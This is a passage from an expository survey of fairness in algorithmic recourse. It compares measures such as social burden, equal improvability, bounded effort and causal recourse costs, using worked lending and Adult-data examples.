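The name is easy to confuse with Sharma and colleagues' burden, which covers all rejected people. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), an overview of the field, also describes a hybrid measure that combines a group's burden with its false negative rate, the share of qualified people whom the classifier rejects.

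Two groups can have the same social burden but very different mean costs. In the income example, the credit card company approves all qualified people and no one else, so social burden is zero in both groups, although their mean costs are 0.80 and 1.60.

The reverse happens in the earlier lending example. The two groups are equally creditworthy, but the minority's scores are noisier, and a cut-off of 600 on the raw scores gives parity. A person counts as qualified if her true creditworthiness is at least 600. The measures then give the following results.

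| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shortfall of all the rejected | 52 | 65 |
| Share of the qualified who are rejected | 13% | 24% |
| Mean shortfall of the qualified but rejected | 16 | 36 |
| Social burden | 2.0 | 8.5 |

The minority's mean cost is a quarter higher than the majority's, but its social burden is more than four times as high. Noisy scores make the bank reject more of the qualified minority applicants and leave them further from the cut-off.

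The difficulty is finding out who was qualified. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it usually has to estimate how many of its rejected applicants would have repaid. In a simulation or a historical data set, the analyst has a label for everyone.

### The share of the rejected within reach

Someone who needs a loan this year may care less about the average cost than about whether she can meet the cost in time. Guldogan, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Equal Improvability*, define a measure for this. They fix an effort budget *δ* and require that the same share of each group's rejected members can get accepted within it:

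P(recourse cost ≤ *δ* | rejected, group 1) = P(recourse cost ≤ *δ* | rejected, group 2)

Only some changes count as effort. They divide features into improvable ones, such as salary or a student's grades; immutable ones, such as race; and manipulable ones, which a person can change without becoming better qualified, such as marital status in college admissions. The budget applies only to improvable features, and the rest stay fixed.

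In the 600/560 example, a budget of 40 points lets everyone who scores between 600 and 640 reach the cutoff. That is 34 percent of group 1 and 15 percent of group 2. The bank rejects 84 percent of each group, so the budget is enough for 41 percent of rejected applicants in group 1 and 18 percent in group 2.

| Budget | Group 1's rejected within reach | Group 2's rejected within reach | Gap in percentage points |
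|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 8% | 10 |
| 40 | 41% | 18% | 23 |
| 80 | 81% | 41% | 41 |
| 160 | 99.8% | 81% | 19 |

Group 2 always needs twice the budget to get the same share of its rejected members accepted. But the gap in percentage points depends heavily on the budget, and would disappear if the budget were very small or very large. An auditor can therefore make the inequality look small by choosing a budget near either extreme.

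An earlier condition, which Heidari and colleagues proposed in 2019 under the name bounded effort, can be written almost identically. The difference, as the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) explains, is that equal improvability considers only rejected people. Bounded effort instead compares the share of the whole group who are rejected and within reach, so

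bounded-effort share = share of the rejected within reach × rejection rate

A classifier that satisfies any two of demographic parity, equal improvability and bounded effort therefore also satisfies the third, as long as it rejects someone in each group and the budget is large enough to help someone.

When acceptance rates differ, the bounded-effort measure can make the worse-off group look better off. Suppose a bank rejects 10 percent of one group and 80 percent of another, and that all of those rejected in the first group but only half of those rejected in the second could gain acceptance within the effort limit. The bounded-effort shares are 10 and 40 percent, which favors the second group, even though its members are more likely to be rejected and less likely to overcome a rejection.

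Guldogan and colleagues prefer a budget to a mean because one extreme case can distort a mean. Adding one person who needs effort *M* to a data set of *n* people can widen the gap in mean effort by about *M*/*n*, which has no upper limit because *M* can be arbitrarily large. The gap in the share within reach grows by at most about 1/*n*. However, when the budget is 40, someone 41 points short counts the same as someone 400 points short.

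They prove that the two measures agree when both groups' scores are normal with the same spread. A classifier that satisfies equal improvability then also equalises mean cost, even if it uses separate cut-offs, because each cut-off must lie equally far from its group's mean, which also gives demographic parity.

When the two groups' scores have unequal spreads, equalizing one measure of recourse need not equalize another. If the bank in the 600/560 example keeps group 1's cut-off at 640 and lowers group 2's to about 551, 41 percent of the rejected applicants in each group are within 40 points of acceptance. But the rejected applicants' mean distance from the cut-off is 52 points in group 1 and 61 in group 2, and the bank accepts 16 percent of group 1 and 54 percent of group 2.

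### Training a classifier for equal improvability

Guldogan and colleagues also trained classifiers to meet their condition. They minimise

(1 − *λ*) × average prediction loss + *λ* × penalty for unequal improvability

where *λ* sets how much accuracy to trade for equality. To compute the penalty, the algorithm first finds the highest score each rejected person could reach within the budget. A linear model has an exact formula for this, and for a neural network the algorithm takes repeated small steps that raise the score.

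A count of people who cross the cut-off jumps as the model changes, which makes it hard to optimise, so they tried three smoother penalties. One is the squared covariance between group membership and the highest reachable score. Another uses a smoothed estimate of the share who would cross. The third compares how far the groups' rejected members would still be from acceptance after their best effort, and it gave these results with logistic regression:

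| Data | Groups | Budget | Error rate, before and after | Disparity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 20,000 people | Two artificial groups | 0.5 units per feature | 22.1% → 24.6% | 11.7 → 0.2 points |
| German credit, 1,000 people | Over and under 30 | One level per feature | 22.0% → 23.7% | 4.1 → 1.5 points |
| California incomes, 195,665 people | Men and women | Three levels of education | 18.4% → 19.3% | 3.1 → 0.6 points |

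Disparity here is the largest difference between the share of a group's rejected people who are within reach and the same share for all rejected people. The German result is the least certain, because the test set contained only 200 people. In the Californian data, the disparity was small to begin with, and removing most of it added about one error per hundred people.

They also simulated several rounds of rejected people responding to the classifier. In each round, everyone below the cut-off improves by 1/(shortfall + 0.25)², so people further away improve less, and the classifier then sets new cut-offs. The two groups' distributions converged faster under equal improvability than under parity, equal mean cost or the other rules they tried. In a second model of effort, equal improvability still brought the groups together, while most of the other rules made them less alike.

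The formula for effort probably explains much of the first simulation's result. It lets a person just below the cut-off gain up to 16 units, in populations whose starting spreads were between 0.5 and 2. It also assumes that people further from the cut-off make less effort, which is the problem equal improvability is meant to counter. In the three starting populations with unequal means, parity, equal mean cost, bounded effort and equal improvability all did better than an unconstrained classifier. Guldogan and colleagues make no such claim for the fourth, which has the same two distributions as the income example, with equal means and spreads of 1 and 2.

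### When a mean and a budget favour different groups

Suppose half of one group's rejected members are 1 unit from acceptance and half are 9 units away, while all of the other group's are 4 units away. The first group is worse off on average, with a mean distance of 5 rather than 4. If people can move at most 2 units, the first group is better off, because half of its rejected members can gain acceptance and none of the second group's can. If people can move up to 5 units, the first group is worse off again, because still only half of its rejected members can gain acceptance, while all of the second group's can.

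*Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Tsopelas et al., 2023) gives an example with the same feature. A company uses a classifier to choose employees for promotion, based on factors such as efficiency and the value of the contracts they manage. The classifier rejects five employees of each race, so demographic parity holds if the company employs equal numbers of each. The recourse costs are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 for one race and 1, 1, 1, 2 and 6 for the other.

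The mean cost of recourse is 2 for the first race and 2.2 for the second, which suggests unfairness to the second. But if actions that cost more than 2 are unrealistic, 60 percent of rejected employees of the first race and 80 percent of those of the second can win promotion. The second race's mean is higher only because of the employee with a cost of 6. Without that person, it would be 1.25.

Plotting the share of each group's rejected members whose recourse cost is at most *c*, for every value of *c*, shows when such reversals can happen. Kavouras and colleagues call this curve the effectiveness-cost distribution. The share of rejected members whose recourse cost is within a given budget is the height of the curve at that budget. The median is the cost at which the curve reaches 50 percent, and the mean is the area between the curve and the 100 percent line. If one group's curve is never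 below the other's, that group does at least as well on all three measures. If the curves cross, which group does better can depend on the measure.

Under parity, the two groups' curves cannot cross if scores are normal, because one curve is a stretched copy of the other. In the 600/560 example, the medians are 48 and 96 points, and group 2 is worse off at every budget.

In real data, the group with worse recourse can change with the budget. Kavouras and colleagues trained a model on data from a Chicago police risk list. One subgroup they examined was people with a gang affiliation, two narcotics arrests and a falling trend in criminal activity. Within this subgroup, the share who could obtain the favourable classification with a budget of 1 was 14 percentage points lower among white people than among Black people. With a budget of 10, it was 15 points lower among Black people.

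### Choice of actions and comparisons within subgroups

Kavouras and colleagues define several measures. Two of them, equal effectiveness and equal choice for recourse, do not use costs at all.

| Measure | What the auditor compares between groups |
|---|---|
| Equal effectiveness | The share who can cross by some action on a fixed list, whatever its cost |
| Equal effectiveness within budget | The share who can cross at a cost of at most *c* |
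| Equal cost of effectiveness | The lowest cost at which a chosen share can cross |
| Fair effectiveness-cost trade-off | The two curves at every budget, scored by the largest gap between them |
| Equal conditional mean recourse | The mean cost among those who can cross |
| Equal choice for recourse | The number of actions that each work for at least a chosen share |

In the 600/560 example, the largest gap between the curves is 41 percentage points, at a budget of about 87. This score does not show which group is better off. In the example with costs of 1, 9 and 4, the largest gap is 50 points, but it favours the first group at a budget of 2 and the other group at a budget of 5.

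Most of these measures come in two versions. In one, each person picks the action that suits her best. In the other, the auditor applies a single action to everyone in the group, as a company does when it runs a training programme. Suppose rejected employees of one race could most easily win promotion by securing more valuable contracts, and those of the other by becoming more efficient. Individuals of both races could need the same effort to win promotion, but a course on efficiency would help only the second race.

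Equal choice is useful when nobody can say whether changing occupation is harder than working longer hours. But the number of actions that count as effective depends on how the auditor lists the actions and where she sets the threshold. Among married white clerical workers with full-time private-sector jobs in the Adult data, Kavouras and colleagues found eight actions that each worked for at least 70 percent of the rejected men, but only two that did so for the rejected women. Equal effectiveness showed almost no gap, because the shares of men and women who could gain acceptance through at least one action differed by only 0.04 percentage points.

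Seven of the men's eight actions worked for exactly 70 percent of men, and the eighth worked for 80 percent. The women's two actions worked for 74.5 percent of women. At a threshold of 71 percent, men would therefore have one action and women two, and the apparent bias would reverse. Some of the men's eight actions were also close variants, such as becoming a self-employed manager with or without longer hours.

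The audit covered 12,880 subgroups of people whom the model predicted to earn $50,000 or less. Each subgroup included at least 1 percent of the rejected men and 1 percent of the rejected women. Kavouras and colleagues ranked the subgroups by twelve versions of the measures, then counted which sex was worse off in the tenth of subgroups that each version ranked most unequal. By equal effectiveness, women were worse off in 1,040 subgroups and men in 39. By conditional mean cost, women were worse off in 565 and men in 540. An auditor who used only conditional mean cost would have missed a strong pattern of women being less able than men to change their prediction at all.

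The subgroups that tied for worst on conditional mean cost looked much fairer on each of the other eleven versions, where they ranked on average at least 72 percent of the way from least to most fair. One likely reason is that the score becomes infinite when an action works for a few people on one side and nobody on the other. When the same data were compared by race, divorced part-time workers received an infinite score even though no action worked for more than 16 percent of the white members.

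The measures can also count changes that few people would regard as recourse. Among never-married white people in their forties who lived outside a family, the model would have accepted 70.5 percent of the rejected women if they had married. No action would have led it to accept 70 percent of the rejected men, so this subgroup got the worst possible score on one version of equal cost of effectiveness. Getting married would not count as effort if marital status is treated as manipulable, as in Guldogan and colleagues' admissions example.

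### People with no recourse and groups that all fare badly

Some people cannot reach the cut-off by any feasible action, so they have no cost to include in a group's mean. The auditor can drop them, but the mean may then look fair because it omits the worst cases. Among sales workers in their forties in the Adult data, moving into management worked for 40 percent of the rejected men, while no action worked for more than 7 percent of the women, yet the conditional mean costs were equal. The auditor can instead assign a very large cost to people with no feasible route, but the result then depends on an arbitrary number.

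*Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler, 2022) reports the ratio of the groups' mean costs among people who have recourse, and separately the difference in the share of each group that has any. Both measures are needed because a group's mean cost can be low even when half its members have no way to get accepted.

*FACEGroup* (2024) similarly addresses the choice of budget by proposing to compare groups over a range of costs and shares rather than at one setting. Kavouras and colleagues advise auditors to run as many measures as they can and to disclose their settings, because a particular configuration can hide bias.

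Whichever of these measures an auditor uses, looking only at the gap between groups is not enough, because a bank can close the gap by making the better-off group worse off. If Ruth's bank deducted 30 points from every rejected man's score, the men's mean shortfall would rise from 9 to 39 points and match the women's. The acceptance rates would not change, so the bank would satisfy both demographic parity and equal mean shortfall, even though every rejected woman would be as far from acceptance as before.

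Barrainkua and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the figure for the worst-off group. In one of their experiments on the Adult data, the highest social burden of any racial group was 4.56 and the largest gap between groups was 0.03, so every group's burden was at least 4.5. After they retrained the model to reduce social burden, the worst group's figure fell to 3.01 and the gap grew to 0.85. Every group was better off, but an auditor who checked only the gap would have concluded that the model had become less fair.

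## From distance in score to effort in the world

A shortfall measures how many points a rejected person needs, not what she has to do to gain them. The previous section assumed that gaining a point takes the same effort in both groups. Without that assumption, two groups can have equal acceptance rates and identical shortfalls but very unequal recourse.

### The effort behind a point

Suppose a woman and a man are each 18 points short at Ruth's bank, and both plan to close the gap by repaying debt. Every $125 repaid adds one point, so each has to repay $2,250. If the woman can spare $150 a month and the man $300, she needs 15 months and he needs seven and a half.

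If a point takes the same effort for everyone within a group, then

mean recourse cost = mean shortfall × effort per point

and the disparity between two groups is the ratio of their shortfalls multiplied by the ratio of their efforts per point. In the 600/560 example, parity leaves group 2 with twice the mean shortfall. If each point also takes group 2 twice the effort, its mean cost is four times group 1's. If each point takes it half the effort, the mean costs are equal. So a gap in shortfalls does not prove a gap in recourse either.

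The effort a change takes often depends on where a person starts. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) describes two people whom a bank tells to raise their monthly salary by $700. One earns $8,000 a month and needs a raise of 9 percent, while the other earns $1,200 and needs 58 percent. Any cost function based only on the size of the change treats the two raises as equally hard. Ustun and colleagues addressed this by measuring a change by the number of percentiles it crosses in the population. If far more people earn between $1,200 and $1,900 than between $8,000 and $8,700, the lower earner's raise crosses more percentiles and so counts as harder.

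### Features that people cannot change

Now suppose that the bank has raised its cut-off to 680 and rejects two applicants who both score 662.

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 678 | 678 |
| Credit cards | One (−9) | None (0) |
| Debt | $875 (−7) | $125 (−1) |
| Savings account | No (0) | Yes (+10) |
| Retirement account | No (0) | No (0) |
| Past default | No (0) | Yes (−25) |
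| Score | 662 | 662 |
| Highest score within reach | 696 | 671 |

Both applicants are 18 points short. The first can open two accounts and get the loan. The second can repay her debt and open a retirement account, but she will still be 9 points short. If all the rejected men were like the first applicant and all the rejected women were like the second, the two groups would have the same mean shortfall, but only the men would have recourse.

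Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, call a feature mutable but non-actionable if it can change but nobody can change it directly. Their example is a credit score, which a person cannot set herself but which may rise if she earns or saves more. A bank balance is actionable, because a person can add to it. Other limits depend on a person's circumstances. For example, someone on a temporary visa cannot apply for credit.

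Limits like these can differ between groups even when everyone faces the same classifier. Von Kügelgen and colleagues mention a group whose members are legally barred from a particular job or discouraged from applying for a certification. Advice to take that job or get that certification is less useful to them than to everyone else.

### Changes that cause other changes

So far, each action has changed one feature and left the others alone. In practice, people who earn more usually save more. Karimi and colleagues show how much this can matter with an applicant who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone for whom

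salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000

The applicant's total is $200,000, so he is $25,000 short. If salary and balance are independent, he can either raise his salary by $25,000 (33 percent) or add $5,000 to his balance (20 percent). If we measure effort by percentage change, saving takes less effort.

But suppose that people like him save 30 percent of their salary. A structural causal model represents this with one equation for each feature, which states how the feature's causes and an unobserved background factor produce it:

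salary = *U*₁

balance = 0.3 × salary + *U*₂

The background factors *U*₁ and *U*₂ stand for everything else that affects the applicant's salary and balance, such as his profession or an inheritance.

To predict the effect of a raise, an analyst first works out the background factors from the applicant's current salary and balance. The applicant's *U*₂ is $25,000 − 0.3 × $75,000 = $2,500. The analyst then sets the salary to its new value and recalculates the balance, keeping *U*₂ the same. A salary of $85,000 gives a balance of $28,000, and $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000. Each extra dollar of salary adds $2.50 to the total, because it also adds 30 cents to the balance. A raise of $10,000, or 13 percent, is therefore enough, which is now a smaller change than adding 20 percent to the balance.

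Karimi and colleagues also tried this on 50 rejected people in the German credit data. The actions that earlier methods recommended took more effort on average than the actions requiring the least effort under their causal model: 39 percent more with a logistic regression classifier and 65 percent more with a decision tree. They estimated the causal equations from the data by linear regression, so these figures depend on how accurate that model is.

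Side effects can also make recourse harder. Suppose another applicant at Ruth's bank scores 582 and keeps $2,250 in a savings account. If she uses all of it to repay debt and closes the account, she gains 18 points for the smaller debt but loses 10 for the closed account. She reaches 590, and the bank still rejects her.

These equations leave out how long an effect takes. The applicant may get the raise within a month, but saving the extra $3,000 will take longer. Beretta gives the example of someone who wants a higher salary and could improve their skills through either a training course or college. If college has a large effect on skills in the model, the model may recommend it, even though the course would work years sooner. More generally, he argues, such models can favour actions at the start of long causal chains. He proposes giving each causal link a waiting time and counting that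 time as part of the cost of recourse. The same advice would then have a higher cost for a group that finds it harder to wait.

### Fair recourse for groups and for individuals

Von Kügelgen and colleagues keep Gupta and colleagues' comparison of averages but replace distance, which ignores downstream effects, with a causal cost. Write *r*(*v*) for the least cost of any feasible action that gets person *v* accepted once all its downstream effects have occurred. Recourse is fair at the group level if

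mean *r*(*v*) among group 1's rejected = mean *r*(*v*) among group 2's rejected

With more than two groups, the measure of unfairness is the largest gap between any pair.

Equal averages can hide unfairness to individuals, since some members of a group may face too high a cost and others too low a one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore add an individual definition, which compares each person with her counterfactual twin. The twin is the same person as the causal model predicts she would be had she belonged to another group. Her background factors stay the same, but every feature that group membership affects takes a new value. Recourse is individually fair if

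*r*(*v*) = *r*(twin of *v*)

for everyone in the data and for every other group they could have belonged to. The measure of unfairness is the largest difference between any person and a twin.

Twins generally differ in some of their features. Suppose the applicant who earns $75,000 belongs to a group that saves 30 percent of its salary, and a second group saves only 10 percent because more of its members support relatives. The applicant's twin in the second group has the same salary and the same *U*₂ of $2,500, so the twin's balance is 0.1 × $75,000 + $2,500 = $10,000.

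| | Balance | Share of salary saved | Cheapest action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | $25,000 | 30% | Raise salary by $10,000 | 13% |
| Someone in the second group with the same salary and balance | $25,000 | 10% | Add $5,000 to balance | 20% |
| The applicant's twin | $10,000 | 10% | Raise salary by $66,667 | 89% |

The person in the middle row is exactly as far from acceptance as the applicant, but a raise helps her less. A raise also helps the twin less, and the twin starts $75,000 further from acceptance because a lower savings rate has already reduced the balance.

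Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove with a simple example that group fairness does not guarantee individual fairness. One fair coin flip determines each person's group, *A*, and another determines their background factor, *U*. In group 1 the person's only other feature, *X*, equals *U*, and in group 0 it equals 1 − *U*. The classifier accepts people whose *X* is 1.

| Group | *U* | *X* | Decision | Decision for the twin |
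|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Accept | Reject |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Reject | Accept |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Reject | Accept |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Accept | Reject |

The classifier accepts half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. Every rejected person has *X* = 0 and is equally far from acceptance, so the groups' average recourse costs are also equal. Yet every rejected person would have been accepted without needing recourse if they had belonged to the other group.

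Suppose, for example, that a company promotes only assertive men and unassertive women. If half of each sex is assertive, it promotes half of the men and half of the women, so comparing group averages reveals nothing wrong. But everyone it turns down would have been promoted if they had been just as assertive but of the other sex.

In both cases the unfairness lies in the decision itself. The accepted twin's recourse cost is zero, so comparing it with the rejected person's cost doesn't show how hard recourse is for rejected people in the other group. Raimondi and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing real people. For each person, they select others with similar features from both groups and divide the average recourse cost of the rejected people from one group by that of the rejected people from the other. This follows situation testing, which detects discrimination by checking how similar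 people from different groups fare. They still use a causal model to calculate the cost of each action.

When a comparison of men and women in the German credit data counted only the nearest fifth of the data set as similar, the average cost of recourse for the disadvantaged sex was about three times the other's. Across the whole data set, it was about 1.3 times as high. Averages for a whole group can therefore understate how differently similar people fare, although the narrower comparisons also rest on fewer people. In the artificial data, the gap was smaller among similar people, with a ratio of about 1.5 compared with 2 overall.

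Matching on current features leaves out whatever disadvantage has already shaped those features. In the savings example, it would compare the applicant with the person in the middle row and find a cost ratio of 1.5, whereas the twin's cost is 6.7 times the applicant's. The comparison with the twin includes that disadvantage, but as Beretta points out, we never observe the alternative scenario, so no data can directly confirm or refute a claim about it.

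### A case study with the Adult data

Von Kügelgen and colleagues applied both definitions to the Adult data. They divided people into eight groups by sex, nationality (US or non-US) and age (under 38, or 38 and over). From each group they drew 10 people whom the classifier had rejected and calculated the recourse cost for each person and that person's seven twins. People could change their education, occupation, type of employer and weekly hours, but not their marital status.

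The largest gap in average distance was 0.89, between older US men and older non-US women. The largest gap in average causal cost was 33.32, between older US women and older non-US women. The two gaps are on different scales, so their sizes aren't comparable. Older non-US women were the worst off on both measures, but the group furthest from them differed, so an auditor who used only distance would have thought the widest gap involved US men.

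The effort a person needed for recourse differed from a twin's by 24.32 on average. The largest difference was 61.53, for an older non-US woman who worked 25 hours a week in sales without pay.

| | Cheapest action found | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The woman herself | Work 92 hours a week | 67.0 |
| Her twin as an older non-US man | Become self-employed and work 92 hours a week | 61.7 |
| Her twin as an older US woman | Go to professional school and work for a private employer | 6.4 |
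| Her twin as an older US man | Go to professional school and work for a private employer | 5.5 |

Changing only her sex makes little difference to her cost, while changing only her nationality reduces it by nine-tenths.

The size of these gaps depends heavily on the units. The woman's cost of 67.0 is the number of hours she would have to add to her week (92 − 25 = 67). The costs of professional school seem to count levels of education in much the same way, so one extra hour of work a week counts about as much as a whole level of education. If ten extra hours counted as one level, the woman's action would cost 6.7 and the US man's would still cost about 5.5. The actions also differ in kind, and that finding doesn't depend on the units. But few people would consider a 92-hour week feasible, since it means working more than 13 hours every day.

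The results also depend on a causal graph that von Kügelgen and colleagues took from earlier work, and on equations they estimated with neural networks. They acknowledge that they cannot certify that the recommended actions would work in the real world. The study shows that the choice between distance and causal cost can change which groups look worst off. The classifier did not use sex, age or nationality, but it was not required to accept the same share of each group, so the study does not show how unequal recourse would be under demographic parity.

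### Individual limits on action

A particular person may be unable to change a feature that most people can. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues examined what happens when recourse has to respect such limits in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (April 2026). A hard limit rules a feature out, for instance when someone caring for a parent cannot take on more work. A soft limit makes one feature harder to change than another. They suggest asking people about both kinds of limit before recommending anything.

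Their main data set simulates loan applicants with four changeable features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They varied how many of these each person could change and searched for the action that took the least effort and led to both acceptance and a realistic profile.

| Features each person can change | Share for whom the search found recourse | Mean cost when it did |
|---|---|---|
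| All four | 96% | 0.057 |
| Three | 80% | 0.070 |
| Two | 54% | 0.078 |
| One | 22% | 0.077 |

With two features instead of four, nearly half of the applicants had no recourse, yet the mean cost rose only from 0.057 to 0.078. With one feature, the mean cost did not rise. Comparing mean costs would therefore miss most of the difference if one group faced tighter limits than another.

Soft limits did less damage than hard ones, but could not replace them. Even when the search accounted for each person's ranking of the features, between 39 and 49 percent of people still received recommendations to change the feature they found hardest. That advice would have been useless to anyone who had ranked the feature last because she could not change it.

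Budde and colleagues then looked at gaps between groups. They assigned each simulated applicant a race at random, so race had no effect on any other feature or on who deserved a loan. Each applicant could change only two features, which were more likely to be income and savings for those with a "privileged" profile and the loan's amount and duration for the rest.

When 90 percent of white applicants but only 5 percent of non-white applicants had the privileged profile, recourse took more effort and was less realistic for non-white applicants, and non-white women fared worst. Even without individual limits, recourse took more effort for women than for men. That gap grew when the profiles were assigned at random. It grew further when only the top quarter of earners had the privileged profile, because gender and income were correlated.

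The race result bears on demographic parity. Since race was random, a classifier that ignores it would accept white and non-white applicants at the same rate, apart from chance, and the rejected members of each group would have the same shortfalls. All of the inequality in recourse would come from differences in what people could change, which an auditor could not detect from the scores and decisions alone.

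However, Budde and colleagues invented these limits. They had no representative data on what real applicants can change, and they describe the profiles as stylised. The experiment shows that unequal limits would produce unequal recourse, but it doesn't measure how unequal people's limits are.

### How far a cost function can be justified

Analysts usually choose a cost function without measuring effort. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) lists the common choices as straight-line distance, the sum of the changes in each feature, a measure based on percentiles, and costs learned from users' comparisons of features. Distance remains the default, and *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark for recourse methods, uses straight-line distance to measure the overall cost of a recommendation.

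The income example shows how much can depend on the choice of cost function. The groups' spreads are 1 and 2, and the company approves half of each group. Suppose the groups are equally large.

| Cost measured in | Mean cost, group 1 | Mean cost, group 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.0 |
| Percentiles of the whole population | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Percentiles of the person's own group | 25 | 25 | 1.0 |

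Demographic parity guarantees the equality in the last row, whatever the score distributions look like, provided scores have no ties. Within any group, the rejected members' percentiles are spread evenly between zero and the rejection rate, so on average they have to climb half the rejection rate, and demographic parity makes that rate the same for every group. An analyst who measures effort in own-group percentiles will therefore find no difference in average effort under demographic parity, regardless of the data.

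That might be reasonable if people advanced by overtaking others in their own group, as they might in a segregated job market. It would be a poor choice for debt, because repaying a given debt takes the same number of dollars whoever owes it. We cannot determine mathematically which description is right. Beretta also objects that distances and percentiles assign the same effort to losing ground as to gaining it, although this matters less for recourse, since rejected people mostly need to move in the harder direction.

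*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to carry out plans for reversing a loan rejection. Distance-based cost correlated moderately with willingness. When 14 AI models rated similar plans in place of people, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.76. Distance therefore captures some of what makes a plan attractive or unattractive, but leaves out much of it.

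Distance in score leaves out, among other things, differences between people. Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions*, argue that a single cost function represents a diverse population poorly. Their method randomly samples many plausible cost functions and looks for a set of options that includes a low-cost one under each function. Human judges preferred its recommendations 57 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the strongest alternative. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) instead presents a method that learns each person's cost weights from their feedback.

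Researchers can collect such judgements reliably enough to be useful. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), participants used a questionnaire to rate how actionable different pieces of advice were, and their ratings agreed with the choices of other participants who compared the advice in pairs.

But comparing groups requires different information from advising one person. A bank advising Ruth needs to know only whether she finds it harder to close two cards or to repay $2,250. An auditor comparing women's recourse with men's has to put their efforts on a common scale, which can't be done from each person's ranking of the options. If Ruth rates the difficulty of repaying the debt as 6 out of 7 and a man rates it as 3, she may face a harder task or may just use the scale differently. Economists have the same problem when they try to compare one person's satisfaction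 with another's.

Effort measured in natural units, such as the months each person would need to repay a debt from their actual spare income, is easier to defend. These measures leave out stress and sacrifice, but anyone can check them, and they mean the same thing in both groups. They are hard to combine, though, because there is no obviously correct way to convert months of saving into years of study.

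An auditor who cannot measure effort precisely can still calculate how wrong her assumption about it would have to be to reverse her conclusion. In the 600/560 example under parity, group 2's rejected members need more effort on average unless each point takes them less than half the effort it takes group 1's. That is unlikely if group 2 is poorer and the main way to gain points is to repay debt. In the Adult case, the woman's 92-hour week takes more effort than her US male twin's professional degree only if fewer than about 12 extra hours of work a week count as one level of education, and reasonable people could disagree about that exchange rate.

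## Whether stricter fairness rules for decisions also equalise recourse

Demographic parity ignores whether the people a bank accepts would have repaid. Researchers have proposed stricter rules, including ones that take repayment into account, compare people with their counterfactual twins, or require parity at every cut-off. Rules about decisions alone do not guarantee equal recourse, so a bank that meets one still needs to check recourse separately. Some rules about the whole range of scores do guarantee it, provided that raising a score by one point takes the same effort in both groups.

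### Equalised odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a bank can satisfy parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. They propose equalised odds, which compares qualified people with qualified people and unqualified with unqualified:

P(accepted | qualified, group 1) = P(accepted | qualified, group 2)

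P(accepted | unqualified, group 1) = P(accepted | unqualified, group 2)

They call the first condition on its own equal opportunity.

Equalised odds does not imply equal recourse. A classifier that makes no mistakes always satisfies equalised odds, because it accepts every qualified person and no unqualified ones. The credit card company in the income example makes no mistakes, yet its rejected applicants fall short by 0.80 on average in one group and 1.60 in the other.

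Equalised odds can fail to equalise recourse even when prediction is imperfect, as it usually is. A bank can lower the scores of women it already rejects, as with the earlier bankruptcy deduction, without changing any decision. Equalised odds then still holds, but the rejected women's mean shortfall rises. The same is true of any rule that depends only on decisions, outcomes and group membership, and of any combination of such rules.

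Hardt and colleagues also define a version for scores, which requires qualified people to have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and unqualified people likewise. This version does constrain recourse. Under a common cut-off, the bank rejects the same share of qualified people in each group, and their shortfalls are distributed the same way, so the two groups' social burdens are equal.

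The mean shortfall of all rejected people can still differ between groups. Suppose qualified people's scores have a mean of 640, unqualified people's have a mean of 560, and both have a spread of 40. If 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other are qualified, a cut-off of 600 gives mean shortfalls of 42 and 49. The second group's shortfall is larger because a larger share of its rejected members are unqualified, and unqualified people score lower on average.

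Adding demographic parity removes this difference. A group's acceptance rate is then

share qualified × *a* + share unqualified × *b*

where *a* and *b* are the acceptance rates for qualified and unqualified people, which are the same in both groups. Unless *a* equals *b*, in which case the decisions say nothing about who is qualified, the groups' acceptance rates can match only if equal shares of them are qualified. The two groups then have identical score distributions and identical shortfalls. So parity and the score version of equalised odds together do guarantee equal shortfalls, but a useful classifier can satisfy both only when the groups are equally qualified.

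Most audits apply these rules to decisions. Barrainkua and colleagues trace a gap in social burden to three sources. The groups may differ in the share of qualified people who are rejected, in how difficult a given change is for them, or in how features are distributed among qualified people who are rejected. Equal opportunity removes only the first of these differences.

In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) reweighted credit data and the Adult data so that classifiers trained on them would treat groups more equally. On one data set, the ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates among qualified people went from 1.33 to 1.00. But across all five data sets, the disadvantaged groups' average excess distance to acceptance rose from 0.0076 to 0.0121. Both distances are small on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average includes data sets where the ratio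 was already close to 1. The results suggest that fairer decisions need not bring fairer recourse, but they don't show that fairer decisions usually make recourse much worse.

### Calibration

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines calibration within groups. If a model gives some members of a group a 70 percent chance of repaying, 70 percent of them should repay, and the same should hold for every group and every probability. The credit card company can assign a 100 percent chance of repaying to everyone with an above-average income and a zero percent chance to everyone else. These predictions are always right, so they are calibrated, but recourse is still unequal.

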